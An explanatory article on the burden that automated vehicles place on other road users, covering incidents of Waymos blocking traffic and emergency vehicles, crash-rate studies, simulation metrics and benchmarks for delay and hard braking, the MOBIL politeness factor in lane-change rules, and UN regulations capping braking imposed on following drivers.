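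That investigation is narrower than the headlines about Mad Max suggested. The agency's December letter to Tesla, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), lists running red lights, driving the wrong way, improper lane use and violations at railway crossings, but not speeding or cutting in front of people. Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026, but on 4 March the agency gave it more time for some of them, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). In October 2026, NHTSA was reviewing a petition alleging that vehicles in Tesla's own taxi service speed in active school zones, but it had not yet decided whether to investigate. It put the fleet concerned at about 1,000 vehicles, according to Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*.

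### Cars that stop and block the road

Excessive caution and malfunction can impose on people at least as much as pushy driving does. In early March 2026, a Waymo in Austin blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. BGR's *Driverless Waymo Taxis Are Bugging Out In Atlanta* describes bystanders' video of the car standing across the road, creeping forward, stopping again and finally turning into a parking structure. The Verge put the delay at about two minutes. An official quoted in Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) said it had no significant effect on patient care, but the same delay might have mattered a great deal to a patient with only one ambulance on the way.

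Officials from Austin and San Francisco told NHTSA in a private meeting that Waymos were freezing at emergencies, according to a second-hand account by AI Directory. The head of San Francisco's fire department reportedly said that the cars now frequently blocked fire station exits.

A fault that affects a whole fleet can stop many cars at once, whereas human-driven cars rarely break down together in such numbers. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark across much of the city and many Waymos stopped in the road. The cars were requesting confirmation from remote human staff at intersections, according to an earlier report linked in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026). Human drivers slowed down and waved each other through, a contributor to the San Francisco Chronicle recalled. In Wuhan, China, a system malfunction stopped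 at least 100 robotaxis in the middle of the road, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*.

Smaller blockages attract less attention. After residents of an Atlanta cul-de-sac put up a traffic-calming sign, a dozen or more Waymos backed up in front of it. In Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026), one reader described the cars freezing or overreacting to minor obstacles and causing jams. Engadget also cites researchers at the University of California, Irvine, who reported that automated vehicles often stop dangerously for harmless objects at the roadside. The driver behind then has to brake as hard as if the car had cut them off.

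The broadest collection of cases comes from a 2026 CNN investigation, which Maxwell summarises. CNN reviewed government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints to cities and social media videos, and documented hundreds of incidents in which Waymos allegedly entered construction zones, failed to yield to pedestrians, obstructed emergency crews or drove into flooded streets. San Francisco officials said police officers often have to help with stalled cars. One cyclist is suing over brain and spinal injuries that she says she suffered in a collision with Waymos blocking a bike lane.

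Waymo replied that such incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides, which may well be true. But the hundreds of incidents and millions of rides don't show whether Waymos block the road more often than human drivers do, because nobody keeps a comparable count for humans, who double-park and block junctions every day. A proposal in Arizona to make companies report near misses would have supplied part of the missing information, but it failed to advance.

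Some other road users welcome automated cars. Kendra Ramsey, who heads the California Bicycle Coalition, told the Los Angeles Times that she sees Waymo's expansion as a safety benefit and that its engineers have thought carefully about how cyclists behave (*I feel safer around a Waymo*, 2026).

### The crash record

Waymo's best evidence concerns crashes. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, published *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, which compares Waymo's cars with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Companies must report even minor crashes to the regulator, while people often don't report theirs to the police, so a raw comparison would be unfair to the companies. The researchers therefore read the description of each crash and kept only those that a reasonable person would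 have reported. Across several companies, 22% of 736 crashes on public roads qualified.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent overall.

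According to the abstract of *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), Waymos ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles ran into the back of Waymos 40% less often. If Waymos were constantly braking for no reason, one would expect people to hit them from behind more often than they hit each other. The 40% figure suggests that Waymos don't brake this way, though it leaves out drivers who managed to stop in time.

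There are several reasons for caution. The cars did not use freeways during the study, and they often drive empty, so fewer people are on board to be hurt, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that the weaker San Francisco result might be partly due to inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable. Zipper (2026) considers the whole question open in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. The most serious limitation for judging the effects of the new driving style is that the data run from 2021 to 2024, before Waymo's cars became more assertive.

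Later evidence is more limited but supports the same conclusion. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026, and judged that Waymo probably could not have prevented most of them. It also cites Waymo's own estimate that its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians through the end of 2025. If assertive driving had made the cars much more dangerous to others, these crashes would probably have shown some sign of it.

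None of this applies to Tesla. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because the other companies do not provide their mileage. Engadget reports that Tesla's robotaxis had more accidents than human drivers when they were introduced in Austin. In a letter that draws on a Reuters investigation, Senator Markey's office (2026) calls the analysis behind Tesla's safety claims for Full Self-Driving weak and misleading.

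### Why fewer crashes do not settle the question of burden

Fewer crashes benefit other road users, who are less likely to be hurt or stuck in traffic behind a crash. But delay and forced braking can rise or fall without much effect on the number of crashes.

Waymo's 64 crashes in 50 million miles come to about one every 780,000 miles. Suppose, for illustration, that the cars made someone brake hard once every 100 miles, or 500,000 times over the same distance. If one in 100,000 of those episodes ended in a reportable crash, they would account for only five of the 64 crashes. Preventing all 500,000 episodes would lower the count to 59, a change small enough to be due to chance. The ambulance in Austin lost two minutes without any collision, and The Verge notes that such blockages rarely appear in the data Waymo must report.

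The low crash rate does not suggest a hidden burden on other road users either, because a car that leaves generous gaps and gives way early will also crash less, and it may not delay anyone. To find out whether automated cars impose such a burden, researchers would have to directly measure the delay and braking they cause.

### The same conduct can come from different objectives

Even a good measurement of the burden would not show what the software was optimising. The car that rolls forward before a pedestrian has left the crosswalk may do so because its designers gave more weight to its own progress. They may instead have counted the time of the drivers queuing behind it, which would fit Ludwick's complaint that passive cars disrupt traffic. Or the software may have learned to do this from recordings of human drivers, without a reward term for either the car's progress or the other drivers'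 time.

The cars' earlier politeness is just as ambiguous. A Waymo that always gave way at a four-way stop may have had a reward that counted the other driver's time. But an ego-centric planner would also have waited if it had a large collision penalty and predicted that the other driver would go first. Blocking the road is even weaker evidence of selfishness, because a stranded taxi makes no progress itself. During the San Francisco power cut, waiting for remote confirmation could have delayed a car with any reward.

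Researchers could narrow the possibilities by presenting the same car with the same gap many times, sometimes with an empty road behind it and sometimes with a queue. A purely self-interested planner should not pull out more readily when others are waiting, unless the queue affects its own risk or progress. A planner that gives weight to the other drivers' time should, but so might software that imitates human drivers, if the drivers in its recordings felt pressure from queues. The test would not distinguish between these two explanations.

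Regulators can ask for information that outsiders can't observe. In the December letter to Tesla, they asked for a description of the system's design and operation, but only in relation to the alleged violations. Tesla could answer fully and explain why a car ran a red light without disclosing how much weight, if any, the software gives to the driver behind the car.

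## How can the burden on other road users be measured?

To measure a burden, researchers need something to count, such as seconds of delay, and an estimate of what the count would have been under the baseline. For a group O of other road users, the average burden is

$$B=\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{i\in O}\big(x_i^{\text{with}}-x_i^{\text{baseline}}\big)$$

where x_i is the delay, braking or risk that person i experiences, first with the automated vehicle's manoeuvre and then under the baseline. On a real road only one of the two ever happens. A simulator can run both, but its answer depends on how the simulated drivers behave.

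### Four things to count

Dong, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Ego2Flow*, built a benchmark that scores whole streams of simulated traffic, and several of its formulas also suit the narrower job of measuring a burden. Average delay per trip is

$$\bar d=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\int_{a_r}^{\min(c_r,T)}\big(1-\alpha_r(t)\big)\,dt$$

Here R is the set of trips, a_r is when trip r should start, c_r is when it ends, and T is the end of the observation. The fraction α_r(t) is the vehicle's speed divided by the speed it would reach on a free road, and it cannot exceed 1. A car that travels at half its free speed for ten seconds accumulates five seconds of delay. A car waiting to enter a full road accumulates one second of delay for every second it waits, so delay outside the network also counts.

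In the merge from the slip road, the driver behind loses 3 seconds and the next driver loses 2, compared with a baseline in which the automated vehicle waits. The average burden on these two drivers is (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5 seconds. Averaged over all three vehicles, including the automated vehicle, which gained 4 seconds, the added delay is only (3 + 2 − 4)/3, or about 0.33 seconds.

The hard-braking rate is the number of hard-braking events divided by the distance driven:

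$$\text{hard-braking rate}=\frac{N_{hb}}{D}$$

D is measured in vehicle-kilometres, so ten cars that each drive one kilometre contribute ten vehicle-kilometres. An event counts if a moving vehicle slows at more than 3 m/s² for at least 0.3 seconds.

Risk is harder to observe, and Dong and colleagues approximate it by the share of following time in which the time to collision (TTC) is under 1.5 seconds:

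$$\text{low-TTC share}=\frac{\text{time with } h/\Delta v<1.5\text{ s}}{\text{total following time}}$$

where h is the gap between the bumpers and Δv is the speed at which it is closing.

These two measures can give different results for the same manoeuvre. Suppose the slow van from the earlier example enters the lane at 15 m/s, ten metres ahead of a driver doing 20 m/s. The time to collision is 10/5 = 2 seconds. If she starts braking at 4 m/s² within half a second, it never falls below 1.5 seconds, so the low-TTC share stays at zero. But her braking lasts more than a second, so it counts as a hard-braking event. If she has twice the distance and brakes gently, neither measure counts the manoeuvre, even though it still delays her.

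The last measure follows a disturbance down a line of cars. For each car i, A_i is its average speed before the disturbance minus its lowest speed afterwards, and the peak speed-loss ratio is

$$G=\frac{\max_i A_i}{A_0}$$

where A_0 is the speed that the leader lost. If the leader slows from 14 to 10 m/s and a car further back drops to 8 m/s, the ratio is 6/4 = 1.5. Any value above 1 means that somebody behind lost more speed than the leader did. This person may never have seen the manoeuvre that started it, and a measurement limited to the car directly behind would miss her.

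All four measures cover only vehicles, so they leave out a pedestrian who steps back onto the kerb because a car rolled forward.

### Why replayed traffic cannot show a burden

Many research groups test planners by log replay, in which the other cars follow recorded paths and do not react, as in NAVSIM's first version. Every planner then faces identical traffic, but for delay and braking, x_i is also the same with the manoeuvre as under the baseline, so B is always zero.

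Replayed cars follow their recorded paths, so they cannot react if the automated vehicle pulls in front of them. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ReactSim-Bench*, measured how often replay fails in this way. They took 2,636 nine-second scenes from nuPlan, a large collection of recorded driving, and changed the automated vehicle's path, for example by having it set off earlier, choose another lane or take a different turning. When they replayed the other cars unchanged, at least one collided with the automated vehicle in 83% of the scenes, and the time to collision fell below half a second in 98%.

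The researchers picked paths that would force other cars to respond, so those percentages are not typical of ordinary driving. They also checked by hand that reasonable drivers could avoid the conflicts. In most of these scenes, a real driver would therefore have braked or moved aside, but the replay shows a crash instead.

Some researchers deliberately train policies in replayed traffic. *DriveMLP* (2026) describes a policy whose reward depends on how far the vehicle strays from the recorded human driver's path. If other cars reacted to the vehicle, that path might no longer suit the traffic, so the reward would not be well defined. Because replayed cars do not react, the policy never delays another driver during training.

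### What reacting drivers add and distort

The usual remedy is to let the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) control the other cars, so that they slow down when a vehicle pulls in ahead of them and their delay can be measured. This also changes the tested vehicle's own results. According to *CaRL* (2025), a learned planner called Diffusion Planner scores 90 out of 100 in replayed nuPlan traffic and 83 when the other cars react.

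IDM cars brake and accelerate but do not steer around obstacles. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced them with learned drivers that can also move sideways, which reversed the ranking of two planners. On a set of difficult scenes with IDM traffic, the rule-based planner PDM-Closed scored 75.2 and Diffusion Planner scored 68.8. With the learned drivers, PDM-Closed scored 67.3 and Diffusion Planner scored 75.7. These scores rate the tested vehicle rather than the burden on others, but a burden score would depend even more directly on how the simulated drivers respond.

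Learned driver models are also imperfect because they tend to repeat the recorded behavior. Zhang and colleagues tested six learned traffic models on their altered scenes and counted the surrounding vehicles that were at fault in a collision with the automated vehicle. Replay produced 0.98 such vehicles per scene, compared with 0.14 for TrajTok, the best model, and 0.62 for CTG.

A model can look very realistic and still react poorly to vehicles it doesn't control. When the CATK model controlled every vehicle, including the automated one, it produced about 0.01 collisions per scene, because it could coordinate both sides of each encounter. When the automated vehicle's path was set outside the model, the rate rose to 0.14, about fifteen times as high.

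One of the scenes resembles the merge from the slip road. The automated vehicle leaves a ramp earlier than it did in the recording, so the car behind has to yield. Under CTG, that car keeps close to its recorded path and hits the automated vehicle. Under CATK, it slows down, but not enough to avoid a collision. Under TrajTok, it brakes in time.

A researcher measuring how much this merge burdens the driver behind would therefore get a different estimate from each model. Even TrajTok's estimate would be uncertain. The benchmark tests whether simulated drivers avoid crashes, stay on the road and move in physically possible ways. It cannot test whether they brake as hard as people would, because nobody recorded a person's response to the altered path. A model whose drivers brake far too cautiously could score well while overestimating the burden.

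### Ego2Flow

Ego2Flow, a November 2026 preprint by Dong and colleagues, tests how adding a particular driving policy affects a road network where the other traffic reacts. The researchers built six maps for the driving simulator CARLA from real streets in Austin, Detroit, Miami, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh and Washington, D.C. Each city has eight test areas, for a total of 48 scenarios. Four of the areas have steady traffic, two have a bottleneck such as a closed lane, and two have a leading car that suddenly slows so that the researchers can follow the disturbance as it spreads to the cars behind.

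Every policy goes through each scenario twice. In one run, it drives all the vehicles except the leading car. In the other, it drives about 30% of them, and BasicAgent, a controller supplied with CARLA, drives the rest. Routes, weather and trip schedules stay the same for every policy.

The benchmark has eight metrics: the four already described, plus completed trips, collisions per vehicle-kilometre, variation in speed and energy use. To put them on one scale, Dong and colleagues convert the share of trips completed directly into a score and pass each of the others through

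$$u(x)=\frac{1}{1+x/c}$$

where x is the measured value and c is a fixed constant for that metric. The score is 1 when x is zero and falls to 0.5 when x equals c. The total is the plain average of the eight scores, multiplied by 100.

Two of the five policies tested are rule-based controllers, one based on the IDM and the other CARLA's own Traffic Manager. The other three, LEAD, UniAD and Alpamayo, are end-to-end systems, which use a learned model to turn sensor data into driving decisions. Higher scores are better throughout.

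| Policy | Delay | Collisions | Low TTC | Hard braking | Peak speed loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM-based controller | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 71.8 |
| CARLA Traffic Manager | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 64.6 |
| LEAD | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 54.2 |
| UniAD | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 49.2 |
| Alpamayo | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 37.5 |

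We can use the constants to convert the scores back into rough quantities if we assume, for simplicity, that all scenarios were alike. For delay, c is 60 seconds, so the IDM-based controller's score corresponds to about 20 seconds lost per trip and Alpamayo's to about 72 seconds. LEAD's score for peak speed loss corresponds to a ratio of more than 5. This would happen, for example, if the leader slowed by 2 m/s and a car further back slowed by more than 10 m/s.

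Dong and colleagues point out that LEAD does well on benchmarks that rate only the ego vehicle, and suggest that such results do not necessarily carry over to traffic as a whole. That seems likely, but the comparison with the rule-based controllers is weak support for it. The two rule-based controllers read the positions and speeds of other vehicles directly from the simulator, while the end-to-end systems have to estimate them from sensor data, so part of the gap may come from having less information about other vehicles rather than from worse driving.

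The collision scores should also be treated with caution. Alpamayo's corresponds to about three collisions per vehicle-kilometre, which suggests that the system cannot cope with these simulated streets, however much weight it gives to other drivers. Even the IDM-based controller's score corresponds to about one collision every seven kilometres, far more than on real roads. Dong and colleagues checked the maps by giving another driving model matched real and simulated images. The paths it planned from the two sets differed by an average of 0.80 metres over five seconds, so the simulated streets at least did not change that model's plans much.

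### Equal weights and shared scores

Dong and colleagues chose to weight the eight metrics equally, and their choice of constants matters just as much. A delay of 60 seconds per trip halves the delay score, and one collision per vehicle-kilometre halves the collision score, so the two lower the total equally, though few road users would consider them equally bad.

The five policies stay in the same order if efficiency, safety, stability and energy have equal weight. However, UniAD scores better than LEAD on both stability metrics, so a city that cared mainly about smooth traffic could prefer UniAD.

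A larger limitation for measuring burden is that the score covers all traffic, including the vehicles that run the tested policy. When that policy drives every car, each car both causes and suffers the delay. In the mixed setting, the vehicles running the policy could be scored separately from the others, but the published scores pool them.

Suppose three of ten cars run a pushy policy and each saves 7 seconds, while the other seven drivers each lose 3 seconds. The savings and losses both total 21 seconds, so average delay doesn't change. The researchers could reveal this transfer by reporting the background cars' delay separately and subtracting the delay those cars have in a run where BasicAgent drives everything.

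*VehicleArena* (2026) measures this burden by comparing the surrounding vehicles with runs of the same task in SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator, and reporting their added delay, collisions and failures to arrive. Seven AI models each drove the ego vehicle. In the basic tasks, GPT-5.6-Sol imposed the largest burden, mainly because it drove slowly and often did not finish its own trip. Qwen3.8-27B imposed the smallest burden in those tasks but the largest in tasks with several agents, where it caused the biggest increase in collisions among surrounding vehicles.

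However, the benchmark's main chart plots improvements as zero, so it does not show that one model, Qwen3.8-Max, had a lower collision rate among surrounding vehicles than the SUMO runs did.

### Recordings from real roads

Recordings of real traffic avoid the problem of unrealistic drivers, but most collections were not designed to measure burdens. *ULTra-AV* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2024) combines 13 open datasets from the United States and Europe. Its unified records describe an automated vehicle and the car in front of it, so they show how the automated vehicle follows but not how the driver behind it copes. The researchers warn that narrow test conditions, such as a limited range of speeds, can bias the results, and that carmakers are reluctant to share data. The Waymo and Argoverse motion recordings contain richer traffic, but each lasts only about ten seconds, too short to measure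 the delay to a trip.

In *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving*, Elayan and Kontar (2026) studied the car behind an automated vehicle, using recordings from junctions and a freeway in Washington, D.C. They estimated the follower's reaction delay, then divided the follower's acceleration by that of the automated vehicle. A ratio below 1 means the follower smoothed out the change in speed, while a ratio above 1 means the follower amplified it. Most values were below 1, but the distribution had a long tail above 1.

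This is mildly reassuring about ordinary following, but it provides little evidence about merges, because the automated vehicles made only left turns at the junctions and 21 of them kept to a single lane on the freeway. The study also has no matching figure for people following human drivers, so it cannot show whether the tail is unusual. Its separate "interaction" score covers only the automated vehicle's own braking and jerk.

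### What the driver behind would have done otherwise

Other researchers compare how people drive behind automated cars with how they drive behind human drivers. They often measure time headway, the number of seconds between one vehicle passing a point and the next. *Impact of Autonomous Vehicles on the Car-Following Behavior of Human Drivers* found shorter and less variable headways behind automated cars, using data from Lyft and the older NGSIM dataset. According to a summary in *MetaFollower* (2024), Wen and colleagues also found shorter headways, and longer times to collision, behind Waymo's cars.

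*Beyond behavioural change* (Jiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) examined why people kept shorter headways behind automated cars in the Lyft data, which contain more than 70,000 trajectories in processed form (*Assessing Markov Property in Driving Behaviors*, 2025). It found that three factors contributed, apart from any change in how people drive because they trust automated cars or want to hurry them along. The first was that the two groups were recorded in different traffic conditions. The other two were that the automated cars varied their driving less than human leaders did, and that they differed from human leaders in other characteristics, such as how they accelerate.

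A difference in traffic conditions alone can make drivers appear to follow automated cars more closely than human-driven ones. Suppose every driver keeps a headway of 1.5 seconds in steady traffic and 2.5 seconds in stop-and-go traffic, whether the car ahead is automated or human-driven. If 80% of the recordings behind automated cars come from steady traffic, the average headway there is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1.7 seconds. If only 50% of the recordings behind human-driven cars come from steady traffic, the average there is 2.0 seconds.

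By contrast, the other two explanations describe real effects of the automated car. If people can follow it more closely because it drives steadily, the car has changed their journey, even if they never noticed that it was automated. A measurement of burden should include those effects and remove only the difference in conditions.

One way to remove the difference in conditions is to compare cases in which the leading cars drove alike. Geffen, Shang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* to compare electric cars with petrol or diesel cars under adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. They found matching cases with dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses two records in time until their patterns line up. The same method could match an automated leader with a human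 one, but it would also remove the effect of steadier driving.

*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compares the gaps human drivers accept when they cut in ahead of a Waymo and ahead of another human driver. The median gap was 7.6 metres for 706 cut-ins ahead of a Waymo and 9.6 metres for 3,172 cut-ins ahead of human drivers. Among cases with similar speeds in the target lane, the gaps were 7.5 and 9.3 metres, so speed in that lane explained little of the difference. But the drivers who cut in ahead of a Waymo were also typically 6.9 km/h faster than it was, compared with 3.8 km/h for the other group. A car that is pulling away needs less room, and matching only on speed in the target lane does not account for this.

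That study measures how people's driving affects Waymos, but researchers could also measure the reverse. They could find cases where a Waymo cut in ahead of a human driver, record how much speed the driver lost over the next two seconds, and compare that with the speed lost when other people cut in.

Another method estimates the missing baseline for each driver individually. In a synthetic control, researchers take drivers who did not meet an automated vehicle and blend their records, with weights w_j, until the blend matches the driver of interest before the encounter. The estimated effect at time t is the difference afterwards:

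$$\hat\tau_t=y_t-\sum_j w_j\,y_{j,t}$$

where y_t is what the driver did, such as the gap she kept, and y_{j,t} is the same quantity for driver j. *Graph-Regularized Synthetic Control for Stable Counterfactual Estimation under Donor Redundancy* (2026) applies a version of this to human drivers who were following other human drivers when a Waymo came into view. It warns that a large difference may only mean that the blend fitted badly beforehand. Since each recording lasts about nine seconds and the Waymo appears at least five seconds in, there is also little time left in which to see an effect.

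A driving simulator with human participants lets the experimenter set the traffic directly. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) reports that people spent 28.5% of their car-following time at short gaps when automated trucks were few and 18.1% when the trucks were common. But lasting differences between drivers were larger than any effect of the experiment.

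On public roads, an operator could get comparable control by switching its cars at random between two settings, one readier to pull out than the other, and recording the vehicles behind. Random switching would even out the traffic conditions and the mix of drivers between the settings. Because drivers differ so much, the trial would have to be large. If their times over a stretch of road have a standard deviation of 5 seconds, the operator would need about 1,600 followers under each setting for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of half a second.

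## What does a politeness factor change in a lane-change rule?

A measured burden affects how a car drives only if the rule that chooses its manoeuvres includes that burden. In 2007, Arne Kesting, Martin Treiber and Dirk Helbing gave traffic researchers a simple way to include it in lane-change decisions when they published MOBIL ("Minimizing Overall Braking Induced by Lane Changes"). MOBIL determines whether a simulated driver changes lane, and its politeness factor, p, is the weight on the acceleration that neighbouring drivers would gain or lose.

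### Two tests for a lane change

MOBIL considers the car that might change lane, the driver who would then be behind it (the new follower) and the driver who is behind it now (the old follower). It begins with a safety limit on how hard the new follower would brake:

$$\tilde a_n \ge -b_{safe}$$

The tilde marks an acceleration after the lane change. *Agents for Traffic Simulation* (Kesting, Treiber and Helbing, 2008) puts the limit b_safe at about 4 m/s². If the new follower would have to brake harder than that, the car stays in its lane, regardless of the politeness factor p or how much the car would gain by moving.

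A lane change that passes this test must also be worth making. *Automating Traffic Model Enhancement with AI Research Agent*, a 2024 paper on improving traffic models with AI, writes the incentive rule as

$$\tilde a_c-a_c+p\,(\tilde a_n-a_n+\tilde a_o-a_o)>\Delta a_{th}$$

where c is the car, n the new follower and o the old follower. The threshold Δa_th prevents lane changes that bring almost no advantage. The new follower usually loses acceleration, while the old follower usually gains some because the car has moved out of the way.

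When the politeness factor p is 0, only the car's own gain counts. When p is between 0 and 1, the neighbours count at a discount, so at p = 0.25 a neighbour's loss of 1 m/s² cancels a gain of 0.25 m/s² for the car. When p is 1, all three vehicles count equally. *Effects of Controller Heterogeneity on Autonomous Vehicle Traffic* (2020) also allows negative values, which it describes as aggressive. The neighbours' losses then count in favour of the lane change, so a car could change lane without any gain of its own, only because another driver would have to brake.

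A positive p can also make a car change lanes when it has nothing to gain. Suppose a slow car could change lanes without changing its own acceleration or the new follower's, and a faster driver behind it would gain 0.5 m/s². With a threshold of 0.1 m/s², the slow car changes lanes if p is above 0.2. *Modeling Lane-Changing Decisions with MOBIL* (Treiber and Kesting, 2009) describes this effect, in which a pushy driver gets a slower one to clear the lane.

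### How the IDM supplies the accelerations

The incentive rule needs six accelerations, one for each of the three vehicles with and without the lane change. MOBIL takes them from a separate car-following model, often the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), in which a driver speeds up towards the speed she would like and brakes when her gap is too short. The gap she would like is

$$d_{des}=d_0+vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{a_{max}\,b}}$$

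It consists of a standstill distance d_0, the distance she covers at her speed v in her preferred time gap T, and an extra margin that grows with the closing speed Δv. The margin also depends on her maximum acceleration a_max and the braking b that she finds comfortable. Kesting and colleagues suggest these values for cars:

| Setting | Normal | Timid | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desired speed (km/h) | 120 | 100 | 140 |
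| Time gap (s) | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Standstill distance (m) | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Maximum acceleration (m/s²) | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Comfortable braking (m/s²) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

In *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000) introduced the IDM and showed that it reproduces the kinds of congestion seen on several German motorways. This supports using the model for traffic as a whole, but it is weaker evidence about how hard one driver brakes when a car pulls in front of her.

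### A lane change on a motorway

An automated car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), 49 metres behind a lorry at the same speed. Another driver follows the car 70 metres back, also at 25 m/s. The next lane is clear ahead, but a driver in it is approaching at 30 m/s and is 77 metres behind the car. With the normal settings and a car five metres long, the IDM gives these accelerations in m/s²:

| Vehicle | Car stays | Car changes lane | Difference |
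|---|---|---|---|
| Automated car | 0.05 | 0.96 | +0.9 |
| New follower | 0.48 | −1.51 | −2.0 |
| Old follower | 0.51 | 0.81 | +0.3 |

The new follower would brake at about 1.5 m/s², well within the safety limit of 4. With a threshold of 0.1, the car changes lane if

$$0.9+p\,(-2.0+0.3)>0.1,\quad\text{that is, if } p<0.47$$

At p = 0.2 the left-hand side is 0.56, so the car pulls out. At p = 0.5 it is 0.05, so the car stays behind the lorry. The new follower brakes just as hard at p = 0.2 as at p = 0, because the politeness factor affects only whether the car pulls out. MOBIL does not adjust the manoeuvre itself, for example by having the car speed up before it moves over.

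### Choosing a value for p

Kesting and colleagues report realistic lane changes in simulation with a politeness factor p of about 0.2, and simulators typically use values between 0 and 0.5. These values reflect judgements about whether simulated traffic looks right and do not establish how much real drivers care about each other.

*Analyzing Cooperative Lane Change Models for Connected Vehicles* (Khan, Basaras and colleagues, 2014) simulated a ten-kilometre, three-lane motorway with 100 to 500 vehicles per lane per hour. It compared MOBIL with a rule based on the traffic simulator SUMO's lane-change model, in which drivers change lanes to go faster and adjust their speed to let others in. Average delay was significantly longer under the SUMO rule, but the two rules differ in many ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the politeness factor p.

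Estimating p from recorded traffic is hard. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026), which studies models of human behaviour for training robots, uses standard MOBIL settings instead of fitting them to highD, a collection of motorway recordings. Its reasons are that lane changes are too rare in the data and that errors in the car-following model would carry over into the estimates.

Recordings also show what drivers did but not why, as TU Delft's lecture slides *Lateral driving behaviour* point out. Suppose a human driver in the automated car's position stays behind the lorry. With a threshold of 0.1 m/s², this suggests a p above 0.47. But a driver with p = 0 and a threshold of 1 m/s² would also stay, and so would one who never checked the next lane. To separate politeness from reluctance to change lanes, researchers would need many cases in which a lane change would bring the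 driver about the same gain but impose different losses on others.

Khan and colleagues describe a German Aerospace Center experiment that came close to this design, in which twenty people drove in linked simulators. When the car ahead braked and a faster driver was approaching in the next lane, most people pulled out if that driver had a free lane to move into. Otherwise, most waited for the faster driver to pass. They also pulled out more often when the car ahead braked hard, which gave them more to gain. Both results fit a positive p, but the experiment did not estimate its value. The people who waited may also have done so because they worried about being hit.

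### How recent software uses the weight

In much of the later work, researchers set p to produce a certain kind of driver. *StylePredict* (2020), which infers driving styles from vehicles' paths, gives its simulated conservative drivers p = 0.5 and its aggressive ones p = 0. The safety limit is 3 m/s² for the conservative drivers and 9 m/s², about as hard as a car can brake, for the aggressive ones. Because the two groups differ in several settings, the difference in their driving cannot be attributed to politeness alone.

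*Non-local Evasive Overtaking of Downstream Incidents in Distributed Behavior Planning* (2022) uses MOBIL in planning for connected vehicles, with separate incentives for the car and its neighbours. *Automated Lane Change Decision Making using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the two followers different weights, 1 for the one in the next lane and 0.5 for the one in the car's current lane. With these weights, the left-hand side in the motorway example would be 0.9 − 2.0 + 0.15 = −0.95, so the car would stay in its lane. The researchers chose the weights heuristically, aiming for the best safety and performance. Such weights may make the software drive well, but they are not an estimate of how much consideration other drivers are due.

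In *Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Time-Varying Traffic Flow*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) reject describing drivers by how altruistic they are. They argue that someone who drives selfishly may have an urgent journey, so it is unfair to judge character from recordings. Their learned policy instead uses how often a vehicle violates another road user's right of way. This makes it easier to say what the vehicle did wrong, but it might miss a lane change that respects priority and still makes another driver slow down. MOBIL would count that driver's lost acceleration whether or not the lane change violated right of way.

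### A weight compared with a hard cap

Regulators have taken a different approach and capped the braking that a lane change may require of an approaching driver. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018) covers, among other things, systems that steer a car into the next lane after its driver switches on the indicator. The system must call off the lane change if an approaching vehicle would have to brake at more than 3 m/s² to stay far enough back. The braking starts 0.4 seconds into the manoeuvre, and the gap must never fall below the distance that the lane-changing car covers in one second. The smallest permitted gap at the start is therefore

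$$S=(v_{rear}-v_{car})\,t_B+\frac{(v_{rear}-v_{car})^2}{2a}+v_{car}\,t_G$$

with t_B = 0.4 s, a = 3 m/s² and t_G = 1 s. In the motorway example this comes to 2 + 4.2 + 25, or about 31 metres. These figures come from the version that took effect in October 2018. Germany proposed an amendment to the clause in 2020, according to the regulatory website GlobalAutoRegs, so the current wording may differ.

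United Nations Regulation No. 157 covers systems that drive the car themselves at up to 130 km/h. Under its Amendment 4, the car "shall aim not to make" an approaching vehicle slow down, particularly when the lane change is not urgent. If traffic makes some braking necessary, the cap is again 3 m/s², unless more specific traffic rules apply. The driver behind gets 0.4 seconds before she has to brake if the car's sensors had her vehicle in full view for at least one second while the car moved sideways before starting the manoeuvre. Otherwise she gets 1.4 seconds.

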